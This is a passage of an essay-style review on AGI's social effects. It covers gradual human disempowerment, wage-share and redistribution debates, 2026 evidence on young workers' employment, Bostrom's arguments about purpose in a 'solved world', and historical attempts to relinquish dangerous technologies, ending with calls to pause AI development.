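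*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the paper together with a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such gradual accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people slowly lose power. The assumption matters because people losing their jobs would still have votes for years and could use them to interrupt the progress. Slower change would give them more time to do this. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that slow change is also harder to notice, and that voters in one country can't stop rival countries from developing AI.

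The economic part of the argument also relies on the forecast that machines will do all productive work. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, traces the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* to a scenario from Korinek and Suh in which there is a limit to how complex productive tasks can be. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario there is no limit, and people keep their share of income. A reader who doubts the forecast therefore has less reason to expect people to lose their economic influence, though an automated army would be dangerous even if people still earned good wages.

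### Redistribution and ownership

If AGI made the economy much bigger, society could easily afford a decent income for everyone. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers earn 60. If output grew twentyfold to 2,000 while total wages stayed at 60, labour's share would drop to 3 percent. A tax of only 5 percent on the remaining 1,940 would raise 97, more than total wages.

Restrepo suggests funding a universal income from the gains, or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. In slides, Korinek similarly proposes using part of the extra output to compensate workers.

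Alaska has tried something like the second idea on a small scale. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident an annual dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. In 2016, when oil prices were low, the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, even though it was very popular and Alaskans could vote. When an income depends on a yearly political decision, its recipients need political influence to protect it.

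People might be safer owning shares in the machines than relying on government benefits, because most legal systems protect property more strongly. But they could sell their shares in a bad year and be left with nothing, and a government that no longer feared its citizens could confiscate property as well as cut benefits. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the best time to spread ownership is while strikes still give workers leverage.

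Neither remedy does much for workers in other countries. A call-centre worker in Manila whose job goes to an American company's software has no vote in the United States, and her own government may have no data centres to tax. She is worse off than an American who loses the same job, and the models of a single economy do not cover workers like her.

### The employment evidence of 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks. It finds no widespread job losses: employment in the sample has grown by about 6 percent since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

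Young workers have done worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent a year earlier. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay hardly changed. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or rose where people use it to help with their own work.

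Brynjolfsson and colleagues use these figures to describe the gap and don't claim that AI caused it. When they compare only the most and least exposed occupations, young workers' employment differs by about 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees reduces the difference to about 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which chance could explain. The adjustment for education may reveal another cause, or it may hide AI's effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. In their summary of the revised study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that the gap is smaller in national surveys.

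The main rival explanation is remote work. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examines 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Beginners need supervision, which is harder to give remotely, so a company whose staff work from home may prefer experienced recruits. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home (the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77).

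Tested separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When Lambert and Schindler test both together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. They also find that firms and regions that offered more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors. They say their findings don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

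Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, but it only reduced the 18-point gap Brynjolfsson's team had found to about 15. Both results can be correct, because one concerns the number of young people in an occupation and the other concerns the share of new hires who are junior. The payroll data also run into 2026, when more employers were using better AI.

The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. This timing is evidence against AI as the original cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI diagnosis flawed when an earlier version of the payroll study put the decline at 16 percent. But AI could sustain a trend that remote work started. Deming's title suggests how this could happen, because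 work that people can parcel out to someone at home is also easier to hand to a machine.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national survey to study new graduates in June, July and August 2026, when they were looking for work. Their unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase. The researchers did find some link between unemployment in 2026 and remote work. Unemployment can also stay steady while fewer young people work in occupations exposed to AI, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop is not unemployed.

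In a study of more than 21,000 American firms, entry-level employment at the biggest AI spenders grew by 12 percent in the two years after they adopted it, NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) reports. The economist Anders Humlum cites this as evidence against the fear of mass replacement. But thriving companies can afford both AI and new staff, and they may be taking business from competitors that then hire fewer people.

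*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which follows employment in American industries from 1978, argues that job losses show up before job creation. If so, early figures could make AI look more harmful to workers than it will eventually be.

Current wage data could also make automation look less harmful than it may turn out to be, because today's systems do only parts of most jobs. When a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the rest can become more valuable. In one version of Restrepo's transition, workers earn a premium for the last essential task that machines can't do, and their pay drops suddenly when a machine learns it. Good wages in 2026 are therefore not evidence against a later drop. Similarly, the number of American horses had been growing for 60 years in 1900, before engines replaced most of them.

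Data from a single occupation would not show whether people would keep their wages if machines could do all work, even if AI took over every task in that occupation. Its workers could still move to other jobs, as farm workers moved to factories, and those jobs would support their wages, whereas workers would have no other jobs to move to if machines could do everything.

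## Whether life would keep its purpose if machines did everything better

Even if no employer needed workers, a government could share out the wealth so that everybody was rich, but people would then have to find something to do. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that superintelligence arrives safely, people use it well, and nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. He asks what would give life a point in such a "solved world".

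### Losing paid work and losing everything else

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy, and he thinks people could cope with it. They would need a culture of leisure, with schools that taught children to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation instead of preparing them for jobs. (Pope Leo, who ties work to human dignity, is less sure.)

Deep redundancy is worse, because human effort becomes unnecessary outside paid work too. Someone who no longer has a job might run to keep fit or study Italian. But Bostrom imagines tiny robots that would condition her body while she slept, and machines that would write new knowledge directly into her brain, as Hammerton (2024) explains in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*. She could still run and study, but she would no longer have the usual reasons to.

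Raising a child is a harder case. Suppose Ana loses her job to a machine and has more time for her five-year-old son. That is shallow redundancy, and she may be glad of it. Now suppose a machine can also choose better stories for him, notice sooner when he is ill, and stay patient at three in the morning. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes Bostrom's point that a parent who indulged in "some DIY parenting" might then be slightly harming the child. If Ana puts her son to bed for his sake, she should apparently let the machine do it, whereas doing it because she enjoys it puts her own pleasure before his welfare.

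Bostrom doesn't think this settles the matter. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), he says there is value in continuing an existing relationship between two people. Replacing Ana with a robot would lose that value even if the robot looked exactly like her and nobody noticed. This seems right for a five-year-old who already loves his mother, but it is less helpful for a newborn, who has no relationship to continue and might become just as attached to a machine that had cared for him from birth. Chace, who reviewed the book, mentions another difficulty, that parenting would fill only a small part of a very long life.

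### What might remain

Bostrom offers five "rings of defence" against futility. One is pleasure, since people with complete control over their brains could feel much better than anyone does today. Another is the texture of experience, or what the pleasure consists of. A woman absorbed in a symphony has a richer experience than one who feels equally happy while staring at a wall, and people with enhanced minds might appreciate beauty that we can't perceive.

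People could also stay active. They could do things like dancing or gardening for their own sake, or adopt artificial purposes, which are goals they set themselves to have something to strive for. Climbers, for example, organise years of their lives around reaching the top of Everest, though nobody needs to.

The remaining defence of human purpose is social and cultural ties. A machine can draw better than a child, but her parents want the drawing she made. A man might cook his grandmother's recipe to honour her, and he couldn't do that by having a machine cook it. According to Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Bostrom also suggests that a friend could give someone the "gift of purpose" by requiring that person, and nobody else, to do something.

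The ties look like the best of the five defences, because they give people tasks that a machine can't do for them. If your friend wants a scarf you knitted, you have to knit it. The gift of purpose is less convincing if your friend wants the scarf only to keep you busy.

Pleasure is the weakest defence against a loss of purpose. People who could redesign their minds could abolish boredom, but Bostrom says they might still lead boring lives. Chace repeats Bostrom's example of Peer, a man in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has rewired himself to delight in carving chair legs. He has carved hundreds of thousands of them and is never bored, but most readers would not want to be him.

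Bostrom also considers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Fully redundant people could not meet this condition. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough for them to love and appreciate the good things around them, which they could do better in his utopia than we can now. Hammerton finds this plausible but complains that Bostrom never works out how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a loss of meaning.

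### Whether invented goals are a pretence

Many people would say that effort matters because something depends on it. A nurse who sits up all night with a patient is doing something important, since he might die if she fell asleep. If a machine were also watching him and always reacted first, her vigil would no longer protect him. An artificial purpose is a goal that someone makes up to have something to do. On this view, it is like that vigil, because nobody would be worse off if the person dropped it.

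Robert Nozick's experience machine supports part of this case. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could make someone feel she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes in her brain. Nozick thought people would have good reason to refuse it, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they are.

People's answers may partly reflect attachment to the life they know. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reported an experiment in which students imagined that they were already connected to a machine that simulated their lives, and chose whether to stay. Forty-six percent chose to stay when he told them nothing about their real lives, compared with 87 percent when he said they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail. Few cared enough about reality to accept prison, but about half would still have left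 a familiar life for an unknown real one.

Nozick's example is a good objection to the view that pleasure and rich experience would be enough. It has little force against Bostrom's other defences, because someone who climbs a mountain in a solved world really climbs it, and the friend who gets the scarf is a real friend.

In *Enough*, Bill McKibben, a marathon runner, shares the President's Council's worry that enhancement would make an achievement less fully a person's own. He values a race because it shows a runner how far his will and training can take him. But no one needs McKibben to run 26 miles, and a bus would cover the distance faster. His example shows that people can care deeply about an effort even when nothing else depends on it.

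The philosopher Bernard Suits based an account of the good life on this fact in *The Grasshopper* (1978, reissued in 2005), a dialogue whose hero is the idle insect of Aesop's fable. The Marginalian (2026) quotes its definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Every game has what Suits calls a prelusory goal, which we can describe without mentioning the game. In golf, it is getting a ball into a hole. The golfer could carry the ball there and drop it in, but she accepts rules that require a worse method because they make the game possible.

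Suits imagines a utopia in which machines satisfy every need and scientists have nothing left to discover. A man there who builds his house by hand, when he could have one at once, has chosen an unnecessary obstacle, so he is playing a game. Suits concludes that playing games is the ideal of existence, because it is what people would do if nothing needed doing.

This is a good answer to the charge of pretence. A golfer doesn't pretend that the ball is needed in the hole. Her goal is arbitrary, but the difficulty and her skill are real. But golf can't give her the nurse's knowledge that somebody would have been worse off without her. Suits raises this problem himself near the end of the book, where the Grasshopper worries that most people wouldn't think life worth living unless they believed they were doing something useful.

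Another objection comes from the philosopher Christopher Yorke, whose *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (2018) examines Suits's proposal at length. As Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) explains, Yorke complains that Suits tells us to start designing wonderful games now without saying what they would be like. People with endless time might tire of games that resembled ours, and we could hardly know whether to want games that were completely different. Yorke asks too much of Suits. Nobody in 1800 could have described basketball or a computer game, and people have not yet tired of chess after several centuries.

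In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the legal philosopher John Danaher takes Suits's idea further. He thinks most paid work is bad for people and welcomes its end, but he admits that automation also threatens achievement outside work. People could become cyborgs to keep up with the machines, but Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people spend their time on games and other low-stakes pursuits. A football match would count, so people would not need headsets. Vector's *Automation and Utopia* lists his reasons, which include human agency, stability, and room for many different utopias. People could choose a community of monks or of mountaineers, and leave if they changed their minds. Danaher's proposal gives people more choice than Suits's does, but the nurse would still have no patient who needs her.

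### Chess and Go

Chess players have lived with a small version of this situation since 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. They kept playing, and Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Computers clearly didn't destroy interest in chess. The membership figure doesn't show that they made it more popular, though, because it includes abandoned accounts, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many beginners.

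In March 2016, Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, lost four games out of five to AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind. He retired in November 2019, telling a Korean news agency that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also been in a dispute with South Korea's professional Go association, so AlphaGo may not have been his only reason for retiring. But his explanation makes sense for someone whose purpose was to be the best at the game. An amateur who plays to beat a friend or relative can keep that purpose however good computers become.

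Most professional Go players carried on, and their play improved. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of the moves had changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

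Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, a move that began a new sequence lowered a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.1 points.

Memorising the computer's moves doesn't seem to explain all of the professionals' improvement. Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement when they looked only at the 60 percent or so of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by then almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. The researchers looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, and they don't claim to have proved that new moves caused the better play. They also measured skill rather than enjoyment. Still, professionals are unlikely to have improved so much if most of them had given up trying.

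### Lottery winners and the unemployed

Lotteries show what people do when they have less need to earn. David Cesarini and colleagues found in 2017 that Swedish winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1 percent of the prize, or about 20,000 kronor a year for a prize of two million. In 2020, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and Cesarini published a survey of 3,362 players, conducted 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players who had won little or nothing, and the effect did not fade. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller.

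Chance decides who wins, so these comparisons are much more reliable than ones between rich and poor people. But few of the prizes were big enough to support someone for life, and most winners kept working. The studies show that extra money doesn't usually ruin people, but they provide little evidence about what happens when work disappears.

The evidence from unemployment is much bleaker. In the classic study, published in 1933, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The men had far more free time but did less with it. Loans from the village library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though it had stopped charging for them. The men walked slowly and struggled to say how they had spent the day. The women, who still had housework, kept busier.

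Poverty explains part of this. The families whose spirits were unbroken had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult, while the apathetic ones had 19. Knowing that their neighbours were out of work too can't have been enough to keep people's spirits up, because almost everyone in Marienthal was unemployed.

Surveys that follow the same people over time help separate the loss of income from the other effects of unemployment. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues used British data from 2009 to 2018 on more than 70,000 working-age adults. When people without a job started working for up to eight hours a week, their risk of poor mental health fell by about 30 percent on average, and longer hours brought no clear further benefit. Eight hours' pay a week is small, so the job itself may have helped, although some people may have found work because they were already recovering.

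Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. Their days had probably changed little, since they had no job before or after, and the main difference was that nobody expected them to work any more. This suggests that much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to meet the expectation to work, and that expectation would vanish if machines did everybody's job.

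### When AI does the work

Researchers have begun to test directly how AI affects motivation. *The New Social Image* (2026) reports an experiment with about 50 people, who found work more motivating when the AI they worked with was less competent. They also found it less motivating when the AI acted on its own initiative, especially if it was very competent. The sample is small, but the result fits Bostrom's account of redundancy.

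A larger experiment gives weaker support. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to judge three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but the researchers told half the participants that a marketing professional had written them and the other half that AI had. At the end, participants could suggest a slogan of their own. About 26 percent did overall, and the AI label lowered the proportion by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13 percent. The label also made the task seem slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations.

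Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, a summary by the same researchers, says the effects were similar in both countries, but the paper says the effect on effort came mainly from the Dutch participants. The paper also mentions an earlier experiment by other economists in which an AI label increased effort on a later task. People rated the slogans as less creative when they thought AI had written them, so feeling outclassed can't be why they held back.

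Bostrom expects machines to help design artificial purposes, which makes another experiment relevant. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) had 470 people reflect on their past year. Some then wrote three personal goals themselves, while others received three that a language model had written from their reflections. The model's goals were more specific and better formed, but people felt that these goals were less their own. Two weeks later, 72.8 percent of those who wrote their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6 percent of those given the model's goals. If this holds over longer periods, people in a solved world might do better to invent their own purposes, even poor ones. A superintelligent designer might also account for this and help them do so.

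People may also find it hard to choose an unnecessary obstacle when the easy way is always available. In interviews for *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), many programming students who used AI said they enjoyed assignments less when it spared them the struggle. In experiments for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had asked AI for solutions were less likely to persist with later tasks than people who had used it to understand the problem. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for solutions may have been less persistent to begin with.

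AI tutors can also encourage students. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* describes several courses in which language learners became more motivated with AI's help, partly because they were less anxious. But those students expected to use the language themselves, and they would have much less reason to learn it if everyone wore an earpiece that translated perfectly.

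### A society that still needs people

All these people lived in societies that needed human effort. An amateur chess player may enjoy the game partly as a rest from a job in which others rely on her. A lottery winner who stops working can help at an understaffed hospital or look after grandchildren whose parents are busy. The evidence from games and lotteries may therefore make a life of leisure look easier than it would be if nobody needed help.

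Unemployment, by contrast, may make a world without jobs look worse than it would be. The men of Marienthal were poor, and they lived in a country that expected men to work. Rich people in a world without jobs would have no reason to feel ashamed of being idle. Yet many of the men of Marienthal lost heart even though they were not redundant in Bostrom's deeper sense, since their children still needed them.

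Children may come closest to living as people would if machines did everything better. The adults around them do almost everything better than they can and provide what they need, yet children still become absorbed in games and drawings. A nine-year-old who dams a stream doesn't mind that her father could build a better dam. But she also expects to grow up, and some of her pleasure may come from getting better at things that people will one day need her to do.

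## Whether dangerous technologies can be given up

People could avoid competing with superhuman machines by not building them. Bill Joy proposed this restraint in 2000, for engineered organisms and self-copying machines as well as intelligent robots. His main critics accepted that the dangers were real but disagreed with him about how much research to give up, who should decide, and whether the decision could last.

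### Kurzweil's narrower version

Ray Kurzweil first alerted Joy to the dangers, and he often defended him against people who thought such dangers impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) says that some relinquishment is right and that he and Joy differ only about how broad it should be.

He thinks nobody could give up a whole field such as nanotechnology, because it results from a general trend towards smaller devices, which countless projects pursue for different reasons. The attempt would also deprive sick people of new treatments and ruin the economy of any country that made it. If governments imposed a ban anyway, he expects the research to go underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise.

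Kurzweil prefers "fine-grained" relinquishment. The Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler founded, proposed a guideline asking nanotechnologists not to build anything that could copy itself in the natural environment. Ralph Merkle suggested building replicators that have to receive their instructions from a secure central server, so that the server's operators could stop the copying. Kurzweil concedes that this is impossible in biology, so the safeguard doesn't help with engineered diseases.

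For the remaining risks, he relies on regulation, surveillance and defensive technology. He points out that computer viruses once seemed likely to destroy the networks they spread through, but protective software has kept the damage below 0.1 percent of the benefit people get from computers. He expects a far more intense response to anything that could kill on a large scale.

The response to Covid-19 was intense, as he predicted. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public that December, much sooner than most experts had thought possible. But the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. By contrast, a software company can send out a repair within hours, and its customers can restore their files from a backup.

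The transhumanist Max More criticized Joy's proposal more harshly. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he calls relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" that would become a dystopia if anyone enforced it. He asks how people could stop every company, government and hidden group from working on these technologies when they have failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect.

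Nuclear weapons are a better precedent for restraint than More suggests. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), counts nine countries with them and says that no group outside government is thought to have ever had one. Treaties and the difficulty of making the explosive material both helped limit their spread. Driving research underground also hinders the people who continue it, because they lose teachers, suppliers and colleagues. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to kill people with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s failed.

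### Dyson and the freedom to experiment

In January 2001, the World Economic Forum in Davos invited Joy and the physicist Freeman Dyson to debate whether technology was out of control. The organisers asked Dyson to take an extreme libertarian position, so he may have overstated his case a little. But he repeated it two years later in his New York Review of Books essay "The Future Needs Us!"

By then Joy had turned his proposal into a list of steps. He wanted an oath for scientists, an international body to examine dangers in public, and stricter liability that would make companies insure against the harm they might cause. Dyson says little about these milder measures and instead attacks Joy's call for international control of dangerous knowledge, which he considers censorship.

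Dyson compares experiments to books. In 1644, when religious wars were devastating England and Germany, John Milton asked Parliament to let people print books without a licence. Books could get people killed, and nobody could recall an idea once it had spread. Milton still thought the authorities should punish a harmful book only after it had appeared. Dyson suggests that Milton's advice might still be good with "experiment" in place of "book".

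Punishing people afterwards works only if society survives the harm. A court could do little about an experiment that had released a disease and killed a large part of humanity. Dyson's best example also contradicts Milton, because he praises biologists for forbidding the most dangerous gene-splicing experiments before any of them had hurt anyone. He evidently accepts restraint in advance if scientists impose it on themselves, so his quarrel with Joy is largely about who should decide. Scientists understand the risks better than most officials do, but they also want to do the experiments, and the people who would suffer from an accident have no part in their decisions.

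### Changing the order of inventions

Nick Bostrom doubts that people can permanently prevent a technology from being developed. His "technological completion conjecture", in *The Future of Humanity*, is that unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. They might neglect one line of research for a long time, but better instruments and general knowledge would keep making that research easier, until even a tiny effort succeeded.

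He admits that the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop however long people tried, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. Joy was asking for the second, so the conjecture amounts to a prediction that his policy would eventually fail. It also concerns what people can do rather than what they choose to do, since many countries could make nerve gas but don't.

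In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argues that bans are hardest to enforce when a technology is profitable and doesn't require rare materials or large factories. He thinks an imperfectly enforced ban is good enough for some technologies, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Later events support him. In 2018, atmospheric scientists noticed that somebody was producing one of these banned chemicals again, and they traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell, and the damage was small enough for the ozone layer to keep recovering. But if the banned technology is a weapon that copies itself, a single violation could be fatal.

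Bostrom proposes "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the defences arrive first. Biologists would work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay anything that made biological weapons easier to build. Physicists would avoid using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build. The policy makes sense even if every technology will eventually be developed, since a vaccine ready before an attack will save many more people than one that comes a year afterwards.

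It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. A virologist who discovers which mutations help a virus spread may be helping vaccine makers, an attacker, or both. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies people should try to develop early because it could help them deal with other dangers, but his book later helped persuade many people to slow its development.

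### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, meaning they can't uninvent a technology. Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than special care.

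Nick Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which an atom bomb requires only glass, metal and a battery. In reality, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In the imaginary version, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling some of them the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have tried to work out why, and nobody could have confiscated all the glass. If even one person in a million had wanted to destroy a city, there would have been about 2,000 such people in the world at the time.

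Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" says that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless people sufficiently change three features of the present world:

1. Governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from secretly doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
2. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
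3. People have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. Governments or ordinary people could cause it, as well as a lone attacker. If a new technology had let each superpower find and destroy the other's nuclear submarines, both would have had a strong reason to strike first. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary people could cause a catastrophe by driving to work.

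He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He sees little hope in making people less destructive. Halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, since a sufficiently powerful weapon needs only one user. The remaining options are much better policing and much stronger global governance.

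Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show how far the policing might have to go. Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious activity, and officers review whatever it flags. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world output. A global authority would have to ensure that every state took part, because attackers might need only one refuge.

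Bostrom also describes the dangers of these remedies. Dictators could use the cameras to protect themselves from rebellion, and majorities could use them to suppress unpopular ways of life. A world government would also have the dangers of any other singleton. He suggests governments could build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it unused, but admits even this might make oppression more likely. He leaves open whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

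Bostrom's definition of technology includes institutions and ideologies, so the panopticon could itself be a black ball. Governments killed tens of millions of their own citizens in the twentieth century, while no private group has killed more than a few thousand people in one attack. That record is a good reason to fear an all-seeing government more than a lone attacker, though it doesn't cover weapons nobody has invented. He also mentions narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories don't need their own machines. These would threaten freedom much less, but they work only while an attacker needs something scarce.

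### Five attempts at restraint

Joy's main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons. As Dyson tells it, the biologist Matthew Meselson happened to be a neighbour and friend of Henry Kissinger, who became President Nixon's national security adviser. Meselson convinced Kissinger, and Kissinger convinced Nixon, that the weapons endangered the United States more than its enemies, because the country was unlikely to want to use them and terrorists might get hold of some. Nixon ended the programme in 1969, and an international convention banned such weapons in 1972.

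The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and the convention provided no inspectors to check. The United States rejected a plan for inspections in 2001, partly to protect companies' secrets. Joy had expected similar resistance from companies. The American decision to give up biological weapons lasted because a nuclear power lost little by it, while the Soviet military thought the weapons were worth having. Dyson still thinks the convention is valuable, because without it other countries would have no legal grounds to complain about a secret programme.

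Gene splicing is Dyson's best case for self-regulation. In 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Early the next year, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. Dyson says that experiments stopped everywhere for ten months and that no serious health hazard arose in the next 25 years. There was some cheating, as in 1977, when San Francisco researchers racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before officials had certified it. But most biologists cooperated, because they had to give up only a few months of work and the most dangerous experiments. This was the narrow kind of relinquishment that Kurzweil favours. The episode is weaker evidence that the rules prevented a disaster, since the experiments turned out to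 be safer than Berg and his colleagues had feared.

The restraint on human cloning has lasted longer. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries banned cloning people. A company linked to a UFO religion claimed in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but never offered proof. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a person may well be possible, yet nobody is known to have done it. Few people have a reason to want a clone, and the method is risky, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether people could give up something that would make them rich or powerful.

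Scientists at a 2015 summit also agreed that it would be irresponsible to edit the genes of future children until the method was safe and had broad public support. The researcher He Jiankui went ahead anyway, and a Chinese court found that he and his colleagues had forged ethics documents. Several American scientists knew or suspected what he was doing and didn't alert the public, although Joy's oath would have required them to report it. Stricter enforcement followed. He Jiankui went to prison, and a Russian biologist who announced similar plans in 2019 failed to get permission. No further births of gene-edited children have been confirmed. Companies are now paying for research on embryo editing, which may make this restraint harder to maintain.

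Mirror life is the closest case to what Joy wanted. The molecules of living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural predators. The group, which included researchers who had hoped to create mirror cells, asked others not to try unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. It didn't oppose making mirror molecules for drugs, since these can't reproduce.

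Nobody is known to have defied the scientists who opposed making mirror bacteria, but those scientists thought the first one was at least ten years away, so their call for restraint has barely been tested. Scientists could also agree easily because no industry depended on making one. Restraint will be harder if companies improve their methods for manufacturing mirror drugs to the point where only a few more steps are needed to make a living mirror cell.

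### Slowing down AI

AI companies have much more to lose from stopping than the biologists did. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*), but the leading companies carried on.

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the letter, tried again in October 2025 with a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. A ban on superintelligence alone is closer to Kurzweil's fine-grained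 relinquishment than to giving up AI altogether. But developers can't know for certain beforehand what a new system will be able to do, so an effective ban would have to cover some systems that would turn out to be harmless.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Companies here face the same problem as states in Bostrom's second condition, since each may prefer that everyone stop but none wants to stop alone.

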